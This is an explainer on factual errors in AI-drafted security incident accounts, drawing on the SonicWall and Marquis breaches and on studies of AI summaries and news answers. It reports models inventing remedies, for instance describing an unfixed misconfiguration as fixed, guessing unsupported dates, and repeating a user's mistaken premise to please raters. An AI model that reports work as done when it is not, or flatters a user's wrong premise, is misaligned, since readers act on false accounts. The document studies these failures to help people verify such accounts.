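# Factual errors in AI-drafted technical writing and how to verify AI-written accounts of security incidents

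## What an AI-written incident account is and what it draws on

An AI-written incident account describes a security incident in text that a language model wholly or mostly drafted, even if a person edited it afterwards. The incident can be any break-in to a computer system, such as a theft of customer records or a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal files and demand payment. The account can be an internal report, a notice to customers, a news summary or a long explainer.

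Researchers and security teams are trying language models on tasks such as sorting alerts, analysing logs and writing incident reports. According to *DeepFaith* (2026), Kramer and colleagues found that summaries written without human involvement often left out key details and introduced factual errors, and that results were more reliable when people took part.

Publishers also use models for small pieces of a text. American Banker's *Marquis breach toll rises to 80 banks, 824,000 consumers* opens with three bullets above the label "Overview bullets generated by AI with editorial review". Only the bullets count as AI-written, since nothing on the page indicates that a model wrote the story below them. Companies' own notices can contain AI-written fragments too. In the advisory on its 2025 breach, the firewall maker SonicWall left an image description with the warning "AI-generated content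 may be incorrect". Without a label or reported evidence, a reader usually cannot tell whether a model wrote a text, and smooth prose is not evidence either way.

### Three ways of drafting

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from statistical patterns in its training text. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that this is why false statements persist even in models that can search the web. No step of the prediction compares a sentence with the event it describes. This process is the same for every account, but the material the model has to work from varies.

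A model given only the request "explain the SonicWall breach of 2025" drafts its account from patterns it learned in training. The draft cannot include corrections issued after training ended, and an editor has no source document to compare it with.

A model can draft from documents that the user supplies, such as an advisory, a log extract or a news story. An editor with the same documents can then check the draft line by line. The main risk is then a poor choice of documents, because a model given an outdated notice will usually produce an outdated account.

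A model with a search tool writes its own queries and drafts from the pages they return. It can pick up a correction published last week, but also whatever else the search returns. Shao gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests separately how well models answer from supplied documents and from memory, which are different abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 scored almost the same when answering from documents (69.9% and 69.6%), but 30.7% and 55.8% when answering from memory. The memory questions were deliberately hard and newer models have since replaced both models, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary incident account goes wrong today. They do show that a model that is reliable in one way of drafting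 may not be as reliable in another.

In practice the three mix. A model summarising two advisories may still fill a gap from its training data, and the finished paragraph will not show which details came from the advisories.

### Parties and roles

Most of the claims in an incident account are about who did what, so a reader needs to know which parties are usually involved. In an invented example, Alder Dental, a chain of clinics, keeps patient files on servers rented from a company called Brightrack. Someone gets in through a flaw in Corvane, a file-transfer program from a company of the same name, and copies the files. Dana Iyer, a freelance researcher, sees them for sale and warns Alder, which hires the consultancy Ellery to investigate.

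| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| Alder Dental | Victim |
| Not yet known | Attacker |
| Corvane | Supplier of the exploited product |
| Brightrack | Host |
| Dana Iyer | Discoverer |
| Ellery | Investigator |

"Corvane lost patient files" and "Ellery discovered the breach" sound close to the story, but both are false. Each is a claim, the smallest statement that can be true or false on its own. Each is also a misattribution, because it attributes an act to the wrong party.

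Real incidents are harder because one company can hold several roles. In September 2025 SonicWall disclosed that an intruder had taken backup copies of customers' firewall settings from its cloud service. SonicWall was both the victim and the host of the files. One customer was Marquis Software Solutions, a Texas company that provides marketing and compliance tools to banks and credit unions. Marquis had suffered a ransomware attack in August 2025 and later blamed it on the stolen settings. In that incident Marquis was the victim and, by its own account, SonicWall was the supplier whose failure let the attackers in, but for the banks the supplier was Marquis. A sentence such as "the supplier was breached" fits both companies, and a writer who loses track of which incident is being described can easily swap them.

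### Identifiers and attribution

Accounts of incidents also carry technical labels, which look exact and which few general readers can judge at sight.

A CVE identifier is the public catalogue number of one known software vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, it exists so that different parties can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. CPO Magazine's *Marquis Cyber Attack Affected Over 672,000, Akira Ransomware Gang Exonerated* reports that the ransomware gang Akira exploited CVE-2024-40766, a SonicWall flaw. SonicWall has said that the theft of its cloud backups was unrelated to Akira's attacks. An account that blamed the theft on CVE-2024-40766 would therefore be wrong, even though the identifier is real.

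An indicator of compromise is a technical trace of an attack, such as an internet address, a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). *Indicator of Compromise*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as something that *suggests* an attack is coming, is under way or may already have succeeded. An account that treats a single indicator as proof goes beyond this definition.

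ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American organisation MITRE has kept since 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action and a technique as how the attacker carries it out. For example, dumping passwords from a machine where they are stored is a technique, with its own number, under the tactic of getting hold of passwords. An analyst assigns the number to classify what happened, rather than finding it on the victim's computer.

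Attribution is a named source's judgement about who carried out an attack, ideally with a stated level of confidence. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) separates three meanings of the word: identifying the machine, identifying the person or group who launched the attack, and identifying whoever is ultimately responsible. In Lin's invented scenario, someone breaks into a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas. The person controlling her computer is a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's head is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service. A writer could truthfully connect the attack to Arkansas, Greece, China or Russia.

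Shortening "we assess with high confidence that" to "it was" changes a claim by removing its uncertainty. The security firm Sophos uses "high confidence" for judgements that rest on consistent reporting from several sources, and warns that they can still be wrong.

### From the event to the draft

Several people or organizations usually relay a fact about an incident before a model processes it. The extent of the SonicWall theft is a good example to trace because the company kept a dated revision history of its advisory.

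Events are first recorded in logs, which computers keep automatically of their own activity, and logs can have gaps. SonicWall detected suspicious downloads in early September 2025. It gives customers a "Last Download Date" for each affected firewall, which it says is blank where the date is unknown. Dating every download in a draft would mean inventing some of the dates, and an invented date is an unsupported detail, a statement that none of the account's sources contains.

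SonicWall, the victim, then published its first notice at 4:40 a.m. Pacific time on 17 September and revised it twice that day. The evening revision put the scope at under 5% of firewalls. Help Net Security's *SonicWall says attackers compromised some firewall configuration backup files* quoted the company's wording, "fewer than 5% of our firewall install base". Five days later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) repeated the figure in *Compromised SonicWall Backup Firewall Preference Files* (2025).

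The technical investigation took longer. On 8 October, after working with the security firm Mandiant, SonicWall announced that the intruder had accessed backup files for *all* customers who had used the cloud backup service. September's figure was a share of all SonicWall firewalls, whereas this finding covered only users of the backup service. The advisory gives no new percentage for all firewalls. Help Net Security's *Attackers compromised ALL SonicWall firewall configuration backup files* put the two statements side by side, so its readers could see the change.

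Copying can also obscure who is speaking. A week after the correction, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued an alert, *MySonicWall cloud backup file incident* (2025), that gave the correct scope. But it also included the sentence "We are working to notify all impacted partners and customers", copied from SonicWall without changing the "we". The next sentence correctly attributes this work to SonicWall, but a reader who saw only the first sentence quoted would think the government agency was notifying SonicWall's customers.

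The old figure was still circulating in altered form by the spring of 2026. Today's General Counsel's *Marquis Ransomware Attack Spurs Litigation Against SonicWall, Class Actions* (2026), a summary of a BleepingComputer story, says SonicWall acknowledged that "approximately 5%" of its firewall customers using cloud backup were affected. "Fewer than" has become "approximately". More seriously, September's percentage is now applied to October's base, cloud-backup customers, which implies that about one in twenty of them were affected, when SonicWall's final statement was that all of them were. This is an altered detail, a number, date, name or qualifier that differs from the source behind it. CPO Magazine applied the figure to another company, writing that Marquis had put the damage at 5% of its own cloud-backup clients.

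Press accounts also misattributed the finding about the attacker. SonicWall's *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience* reported Mandiant's conclusion that "a state-sponsored threat actor" had taken the backups. CPO Magazine quotes that passage as a statement by Marquis. Today's General Counsel applies Mandiant's finding to the ransomware attack on Marquis, which was a different incident.

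Neither publisher has said that a model wrote its article, and people make all of these mistakes without AI. The articles matter here because a model that searched for the incident today could retrieve them along with SonicWall's advisory and the Singapore alert, and would then have four incompatible versions of one fact. Preferring the newest page would not help, since Today's General Counsel published its summary six months after the correction without including it.

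### Faithful and accurate

A draft can therefore be wrong in two different ways, and Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, keeps them apart. A draft is faithful if it agrees with the source it used. It is accurate if it agrees with what happened. (Cossio's word for the second is factuality.)

Suppose a model has only the Singapore alert of 22 September and writes: "Attackers reached backup files for less than 5% of SonicWall's firewalls. Customers who use cloud backup but see no serial numbers listed should wait for guidance from SonicWall." Both sentences match the alert, so an editor who compared the two texts would find nothing to correct. But by 8 October SonicWall had dropped the 5% figure, and a customer who followed the second sentence would be waiting while an intruder had the firewall's settings.

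Even an official source can leave the accuracy of a figure uncertain. Marquis's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* gives the total number of people affected as 672,075. American Banker's AI-written bullets put it at 823,548 or more, consistent with the story beneath them. Rebecca Moody of the research firm Comparitech told CPO Magazine that Marquis had earlier notified 42,784 people in Maine alone, while the new filing covers 96 there. She thinks the new filing probably adds to the earlier count, which would bring the total above 2.3 million. If Moody is right, a draft that copied the official total would match its source but undercount the people affected by more than 1.6 million.

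### Who acts on these accounts

System administrators read incident accounts to decide what to patch or reset, often within hours. In its September alert, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) told SonicWall customers to log in, check whether their devices were at risk and, if so, start containment immediately. Whether a customer had to act that day depended on the scope of the theft.

Banks and credit unions had to work out whether their customers were among the victims and what to tell them. Marquis detected the attack in August 2025 but, as CU Times (2026) reported, informed the institutions only on 27 October and 25 November. Such an institution depends on other people's accounts for names, dates and counts until the official notice arrives.

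Lawyers and executives use the accounts to assign blame. SC Media's *Marquis takes legal action against SonicWall over ransomware intrusion* describes a complaint that depends on one causal claim, that attackers used settings stolen from SonicWall to get into Marquis's network. SonicWall told teiss that it had seen no evidence for this. A writer who states the link as fact takes Marquis's side in an open dispute, perhaps without noticing. Marquis itself faces more than 36 class actions over the breach.

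Officials and legislators read incident accounts to make policy, and for that purpose attribution matters most. Lin notes that a government that doesn't know who was responsible can't punish an attack or easily deter the next one. In its statement, SonicWall blames a state-sponsored actor but doesn't name the state or give a level of confidence. A draft that named a country would give officials an attribution that SonicWall never made.

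## The kinds of error found, and how often

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google, found that summaries written without human involvement often contain errors. Eighteen of the company's security analysts, two thirds of whom had more than ten years of experience, judged and edited summaries of 50 real incidents. The incidents dated from 2022 and 2023, when analysts were unlikely to be using language models in their own work. The incidents were split evenly among five types: break-ins to cloud servers, covert cryptocurrency mining, exposed passwords or keys, malware, and phishing.

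Every incident had a ticket, a file where analysts record alerts, evidence and actions as they work, and a closing summary written by an analyst. The researchers gave the ticket, without the closing summary, to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight model from 2024, and had it write a new summary. The ticket contained everything a good summary needed, but it could also contain outdated or contradictory notes, because analysts write down hypotheses before testing them.

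### Unedited drafts

In the first of four experiments, 15 analysts read tickets and chose between the human summary and the model's, labeled A and B in random order. They made 211 comparisons and preferred the human summary in 128 of them (61%). The preference was strongest for malware, where they chose the human summary 79% of the time. For phishing and cryptocurrency mining, their choices split about evenly.

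The analysts also explained each choice, and the researchers sorted the explanations. Analysts cited a factual problem in the AI summary in 89 comparisons (42%) and a missing detail in 73 (35%). They complained about length in 35 (17%), usually because of padding, and about readability in only 5 (2%).

The 42% is a share of comparisons, not of summaries, because about four analysts judged each of the 50 summaries. It counts the reasons analysts gave for their preferences. Nobody checked the drafts line by line, and an analyst who chose the human summary for its extra detail may not have mentioned a wrong name in the AI draft. The category covers unsupported details as well as false statements. When analysts in the second experiment had to correct drafts themselves, they reported fixing at least one fact in 59% of them, which is probably a better guide to how many drafts contained an error.

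### What the drafts got wrong

Kramer and colleagues quote many of the analysts' objections but don't count them by type. Sorted by what went wrong, they give this list:

| Kind of error | What the model wrote | What the analysts found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong party | A support engineer told a user to change their credentials | A security analyst gave that advice to the support engineer |
| Wrong name | An identifier was the malware's name | It was the incident's codename |
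| Wrong status | The affected users were employees | They were contractors |
| Wrong order of events | Defences stopped the malware before it ran (implied) | The first stage ran, and defences stopped the second |
| Wrong reason | The case closed because it needed no action | It closed for lack of supporting data |
| Inflated severity | The affected machine ran a machine-learning model (implied) | The machine was less critical than that |
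| Invented remedy | The project's owner was working to improve security | The ticket doesn't mention this |
| Omission | Nothing on whether anyone had used an exposed key | There was no evidence that anyone had |

The sentence about the support engineer is a misattribution that gets only the roles wrong. The engineer, the credentials and the advice were all in the ticket, so a reader who searched it for the words in that sentence would find most of them.

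Several drafts included invented remedies. One falsely described the team as working with a manufacturer, and another falsely described a misconfiguration as already fixed. These errors are among the more dangerous for an administrator, who may leave a hole open because the account describes it as closed. The model also presented guesses as facts, and one analyst objected to a draft's guess at how a key had leaked.

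Some drafts contained several errors. The one that called contractors employees also claimed that investigators had identified one of the two users involved, when they had identified neither, and gave the wrong reason for closing the case. That may not be typical. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of model answers to questions in Arabic, annotators marked the exact words that were wrong. Of the answers with an error, 78% had only one, often in an otherwise plausible text. A mistake in an account is a reason to look for more, but a few accurate opening sentences are little evidence that the rest is correct.

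The Arabic collection's list of errors, like the one above, includes wrong roles and statuses, wrong causes, and confused definitions. It also includes wrong dates, numbers and places, which are mostly absent from the Google examples, probably because Google's prompt told the model to write two or three sentences and to avoid dates, code and technical words. Google's study therefore can't show how often a model alters a date or an internet address. The prompt probably also caused some of the omissions. Analysts complained of missing details in 62% of the malware comparisons, and malware is hard to describe well without technical words.

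### What editing changed

In the second experiment, analysts wrote 142 summaries, 67 from scratch and 75 from an AI draft. They said that 33 of the AI drafts (44%) needed factual correction at least "somewhat", 11 needed "a little", and 27 needed none. They gave no answer for the other 4. They also had to add at least "somewhat" more detail to 32 of the drafts.

The median edit changed 27% of the draft's text, or 85 characters. Analysts left a quarter of the drafts almost unchanged. In one edit that the researchers reproduce, the draft had overstated the scope of the break-in by describing a whole cloud project as compromised. The analyst narrowed this to a single virtual machine, named the malware on it (Wannacrypt), and added that the attacker had most likely got in through a weak administrator password.

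Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but with so few summaries the difference could be due to chance. Analysts found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

Thirteen participants then answered a survey. Five thought editing AI drafts gave better summaries, five thought writing from scratch did, and three saw no difference. Seven preferred to edit and five preferred to work alone. Those who disliked editing mostly disliked the fact-checking. One said that when a draft contained made-up details, checking it took longer than writing a new one. Another valued writing summaries because it made them check one last time whether they had answered the investigation's questions. An analyst who starts from a finished text could lose that benefit.

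In the last experiment, two analysts who had not taken part in the others compared the 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the original in 17, and rated the rest equal.

This is good evidence that a model and an analyst together can produce a summary that experts like, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because nobody counted the factual errors that remained after editing. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired editors may let some through. The originals were also at a disadvantage because analysts wrote them during live work, perhaps in a hurry, and they were shorter, with a median of 264 characters against 345 for the edited drafts. A fairer test, which the researchers did not run, would have compared the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment.

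### Indicators, techniques and attackers

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft, covers the technical labels that Google's prompt excluded. It tested four models on the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts, who read published articles about attacks and turn them into reports for customers. Two were the standard GPT-4o and o3-mini, and the other two were GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, both of which the researchers had trained further on security material.

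One task was to extract the indicators of compromise from an article, which takes little more than careful copying. Of the indicators each model extracted, 82% were correct for GPT-4o and 85% for o3-mini, so roughly one in six was wrong.

In one case, the model found a commit ID in an article and reported it as the hash of a malicious file. A commit ID identifies one saved version of a program's source code. Commit IDs are often SHA-1 hashes, which are also used to identify files, so the two have the same format. The model copied the string correctly, but a defender who searched a network for a file with that hash would be looking for something that doesn't exist.

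The models did far worse at assigning ATT&CK techniques. Only 28% of the techniques GPT-4o listed matched the experts' labels, and it found only 23% of those the experts had listed. The figures for o3-mini were 35% and 18%. The experts used judgement in choosing their labels, so some mismatches may be defensible readings of the same article. Others are plainly wrong. For example, one output paired the number T1556.004 with the name "Bypass User Account Control", but in MITRE's catalogue that number belongs to a technique for tampering with how network devices check logins.

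The models also described attackers less accurately than they described methods of attack. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, GPT-4o scored 1.5 on attackers and 3.5 on methods. The other three models showed the same gap. GPT-4o graded all the accounts, including its own, using instructions that the researchers had refined until its grades agreed with those of human experts more than 95% of the time. The pattern makes sense because articles usually describe the method in some detail but often give the attacker's identity as an inference with a confidence level.

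The paper by Chen and colleagues also contains two errors that neither they nor the reviewers caught. The first is an altered number. In their discussion, they write that a tool they built, which checks model output against outside databases, raised the share of correct indicators by 26 percentage points, but their results table shows gains of between 2 and 5 points. The second error gives one model's result to another. They write that the tool improved o3-mini's technique labels from 28% correct to 42%, but 28% was GPT-4o's starting score, and o3-mini started at 35%.

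### How often people make the same errors

Kramer and colleagues had the same analysts judge human and model summaries against the same tickets, so the results can be compared directly. The analysts criticised the facts in the human summary in 9 of 211 comparisons (4%), compared with 42% for the model summary.

The human-written summaries contained errors similar to those in the AI drafts. One described a whole cluster of machines as compromised when the attacker had reached only one virtual machine, the same overstatement an analyst had to correct in the AI draft about the cloud project. An analyst complained that another human summary was full of "hallucinations", such as calling a legitimate tool malware. The analyst apparently thought an AI had written it.

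Both figures are approximate. Reviewers may have marked a true statement as an error because the human author knew it from working on the case but it wasn't in the ticket. They could also have missed mistakes that both summaries repeated from the ticket. These effects are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

The evidence here suggests that people leave things out about as often as models do, though they misstate far less of what they include. Analysts credited the AI summary with useful details in 87 comparisons (41%), and in many of these the human summary lacked them. One human summary left out how the attacker had got in. Chen and colleagues report a similar case, in which an expert read several articles about a network of hijacked MikroTik routers and missed that many of the routers had shipped with a blank administrator password. The team's AI tool found that fact.

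The 4% applies to experienced analysts who summarised investigations from the original file. It would be a poor estimate for journalists, lawyers or consultants, who usually work from notices and from each other's stories. In the SonicWall coverage, articles with no sign of AI involvement changed a percentage and attributed one company's statement to another. An AI-written explainer based on press reports should be compared with the work of writers who rely on similar sources, but the Google study has no figure for them.

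### AI answers about the news

Explainers for the public are more like news than like internal tickets, and the largest test of AI on news comes from public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries grade 2,709 answers given in May and June 2025 by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants could search the web.

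The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for each of the other three assistants. Significant accuracy errors appeared in 20% of answers, at almost the same rate for all four assistants.

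Several of the errors are ones that an incident account could easily contain:

- ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The words came from a minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, and the article that ChatGPT cited had this right.
- After a court cleared a man of murder, ChatGPT wrote that the police had then reopened the case. They had done so while the appeal was still under way, and the BBC's reviewer called the error unfair to the police.
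- Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.
- Perplexity rewrote a union leader's words and kept the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem of this sort.

Error rates depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst with figures that had changed over time and stories that involved many actors, and most security incidents have both. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading story. They could do the same with SonicWall's successive notices.

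The broadcasters are not neutral judges. The EBU's members compete with AI assistants for readers, and the EBU said in its press release (2025) that it was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. But the report prints enough of the answers for a reader to see that many of the errors are real. The EBU also said it wanted to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results.

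### Which errors have become rarer

The BBC ran similar tests six months apart, which give some idea of the trend. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share presenting opinion as fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the number of answers without a direct link to a source fell from 25 to one. The share with significant factual errors fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on this measure. The two rounds used somewhat different questions and product versions, and the second covered only 237 answers, so small differences mean little.

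Measurements from 2026 suggest that models now add fewer unsupported details when they are given the source material and a narrow task. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had recent models explore data such as company filings and hospital records and report what they found. Annotators checked 1,850 of the findings for information that the data didn't contain, and found none for most models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had one of the higher rates, at about 4%. In some failures, a database query returned only part of a patient's medication list, and the model filled in drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the diagnosis. The count covers only statements that were true in general but absent from the data, not plain mistakes.

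Error rates are similarly low in short summaries of articles. In August 2025, the best models on a public test by the software company Vectara added something not in the article or contradicted it in about 1% of summaries or fewer. However, the test uses a program rather than a person to detect these errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also from Vectara, cites the limitations of such detectors as the reason for building a better one. Vectara has since introduced a harder test.

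Results differ for longer explanations written for a lay audience. *Faithful by Design* (2026) evaluates summaries of clinical trials that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for several kinds of reader. On a scale from one to three, where three means fully faithful, the summaries averaged 1.55 for unsupported claims, the worst of six scores. They averaged 2.29 for factual accuracy, mostly because of imprecise or wrong numbers. A single annotator scored only 51 outputs, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, the newer Claude model had broadly the same pattern of scores as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. An incident explainer is closer to this task than to a short summary, because it has to explain what an attack means as well as what happened.

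Small changes to numbers and conditions also persist. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 errors in models' answers based on heart-treatment guidelines. Wrong numerical thresholds made up 42%, and a further 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Invented attributions were the rarest type, at 10%. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often an answer was wrong, but they suggest what to check first in text that a model drafted from documents. In an incident account, similar errors would be a wrong version number in a sentence about which systems need a patch, or "must" where the supplier wrote "should".

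AI drafts also still get dates and the order of events wrong. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports a manual review of all 23 summaries, out of 103, that an automatic grader had marked as less than fully faithful. Wrong dates and sequences in otherwise accurate summaries were one of the three main categories of problem. More often, the model had ignored an instruction but got the facts right.

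Models can drop words that express doubt when they simplify a text. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tracks which terms from a radiologist's report survive in a plain-language version. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each missed about a fifth of the terms that expressed a degree of confidence, compared with 8% and 12% of the terms for diseases. Both missed "suspicious" more than half the time, though it occurred only 46 times. A summary that names the disease but leaves out the doubt presents a possible diagnosis as a definite one. Not every missing term is an error, because plain language has to drop some terms and a paraphrase can preserve the doubt.

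Invented identifiers have barely declined where models work from memory. When programmers ask for code, a model sometimes recommends a software package that doesn't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented, depending on the model. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo from 2024, had a rate of 3.6%. The lowest rate is therefore the same as it was two years ago, although the weakest models have improved.

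Most of these tests used models smaller or older than the best available in December 2026, so today's rates may be lower. None of the 2026 studies counts how often a model credits an act to the wrong person or company in an incident account, and the Google study doesn't total misattributions separately, so there is no trend to report for this kind of error.

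## How drafting introduces wrong parties and altered details

At least five things can go wrong when a model drafts an account, and more than one can affect the same sentence. The examples for the first four come from a fictional break-in at Alder Dental, in which an intruder copied patient files through a flaw in the file-transfer program Corvane.

### Guessing where the source is silent

Suppose Alder's notice to patients gives 3 June as the day the company learned of the theft, but no date for the break-in. A user asks a model to turn the notice into a timeline. Timelines normally start with the break-in, so the model writes, "On 28 May, attackers exploited a flaw in Corvane." The date is plausible, but nothing in the notice supports it.

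In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of the four of whom work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text in which nobody has marked statements as true or false. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

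They also prove a lower limit on such errors, based on a test in which the model must pick out the true statements from a list that is half true and half false. When the model writes about the same subject, its rate of false statements will be at least about twice its error rate on this test. A model that can't tell true from false at all gets half the list wrong, so nearly everything it writes on the subject will be false. For facts without a pattern, the limit is roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a model that has been through only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The date of a break-in at a small chain of clinics is a fact of this kind.

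In the second stage, developers tune the model, partly to remove such errors, and compare it with others on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit. Suppose the model's best guess, 28 May, has a 30% chance of being right. Its expected score depends on how the test treats mistakes:

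| Answer | Mistakes cost nothing | Mistakes cost 9 points |
|---|---|---|
| "28 May" | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 |
| "The notice gives no date" | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column follows a rule the researchers propose. The test's instructions state a confidence level, *t*, and each mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

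*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A scoreboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

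Developers also train models on the preferences of human raters. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often favour a confident answer over a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that they also prefer answers that agree with them. A request that contains a mistake, such as "explain how Corvane lost Alder's files", may therefore get a draft that repeats it.

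Cossio and OpenAI disagree about whether training could ever remove the guesses. Cossio relies on a mathematical proof that every language model must be wrong about some inputs, and concludes that developers can only reduce and manage the problem. OpenAI argues that a model can decline to answer instead of guessing. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof allows only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as a mistake. An incident account can usually say that a detail is unknown.

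The argument about scoring fits exam questions better than long texts, where a model could leave the date out. It probably applies most strongly when a template has a section that must be filled in, such as "Root cause". Cisco's incident-response team, Talos, found that conclusions can also vary between runs. Given the same facts about a data breach, a model might recommend a password reset for everyone in one draft and for only some people in the next.

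### Dropping the actor or the qualifier

Ellery, the consultancy investigating for Alder, might write, "Brightrack's engineers, who went through the server logs at our request, think the intruder may have copied up to 40,000 patient files." A model condensing this into one short line could write, "Ellery confirmed the theft of 40,000 patient files." The name and number both come from the source, but the short version attributes Brightrack's finding to Ellery and presents a possible maximum as a confirmed count.

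A short sentence has little room to say who told whom, or for qualifiers like "may" and "up to". The radiology summaries described earlier omitted words of doubt more often than disease names. Brevity may also explain why the Google draft credited a support engineer with a security analyst's advice, though Kramer and colleagues did not test the cause.

The risk is greater when a source leaves out the actor. Suppose a notice includes the sentence "Patient files were taken from a server at Brightrack." A headline needs a subject, and Brightrack is the only company in the sentence, so the headline might become "Brightrack leaks patient files." That would blame the host for a theft that happened through another company's software.

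Cossio calls these errors intrinsic, meaning that the draft contradicts its input. An editor who has the input can, in principle, find them. A model asked only to polish the style can make the same cuts after someone has checked the facts.

### Merging reports or events

Suppose a user gives a model two documents about Brightrack's servers. One is Ellery's report on the theft from Alder. The other is Brightrack's notice about a ransomware attack on a different customer, which took several servers offline on 2 June. The model treats them as descriptions of one event and writes, "Ransomware attackers took Alder Dental's servers offline on 2 June and copied patient files." This sentence combines the outage from the notice with the copied files from Ellery's report, although they were separate incidents affecting different customers.

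*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that conflicting reports were the most common source of failure for general-purpose models. The researchers tested eight such models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and seven that specialise in security. The tasks, drawn from four existing benchmarks and public databases, included building timelines, naming attackers and recommending patches.

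To find the failures, the researchers scored each answer by its similarity to a reference text and sorted them into bands by score. They read samples from each band to decide which scores meant failure, and a program applied those cut-offs to most of the rest. They then read some of the failures and listed the causes, adding a new one whenever a failure fitted none of them. Four language models labelled every failure twice, the second time after being shown each other's labels. People decided the cases where the models disagreed or a label changed, which came to less than 2%.

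The results closely match those of human annotators for conflicting reports (22.3% in both cases), but less closely for reasoning from memorised patterns (10.0% against 7.6%). Matching totals don't prove that the individual labels are right. The categories also overlap, because one answer can fail for several reasons, and some of the tasks, such as fixing software bugs, differ greatly from writing an incident account. The percentages are therefore best read as a rough ranking of causes.

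In one case study, a report on an attack cited PrintNightmare, one of many vulnerabilities listed together in Microsoft's monthly security bulletins. GPT-5 wrongly inferred that the attackers had exploited all the others on the list too. Another case concerned the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers. Some advisories described the patches as a full solution, while others warned that web shells, small programs that let an attacker back in, could survive patching. A system that used the model Qwen accepted the claim that the patches were a full solution.

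A draft can also include material from a document that the user has removed. When Cisco's team edited several sample reports on rehearsed incidents in one session, content from one report's notes appeared in another, even after the team had deleted those notes from the project. The team concluded that each prompt needs a new session. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often pointed out conflicts in the source notes without being asked, so some models give an editor a chance to resolve them before they reach the draft.

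### Repeating a claim after its correction

Alder reported 4,000 affected patients in its first notice and raised the number to 40,000 in a second notice a month later. A model that has only the first notice writes that the breach affected 4,000 patients, which matches the source but is too low by a factor of ten. A draft that repeats SonicWall's figure of 5% makes the same kind of error.

A model that drafts from memory may have seen both numbers in training. The earlier one probably appeared more often, because news coverage tends to be heaviest in the first days. Models learn from repetition. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors in their training text, although the second stage of training removes some common misconceptions.

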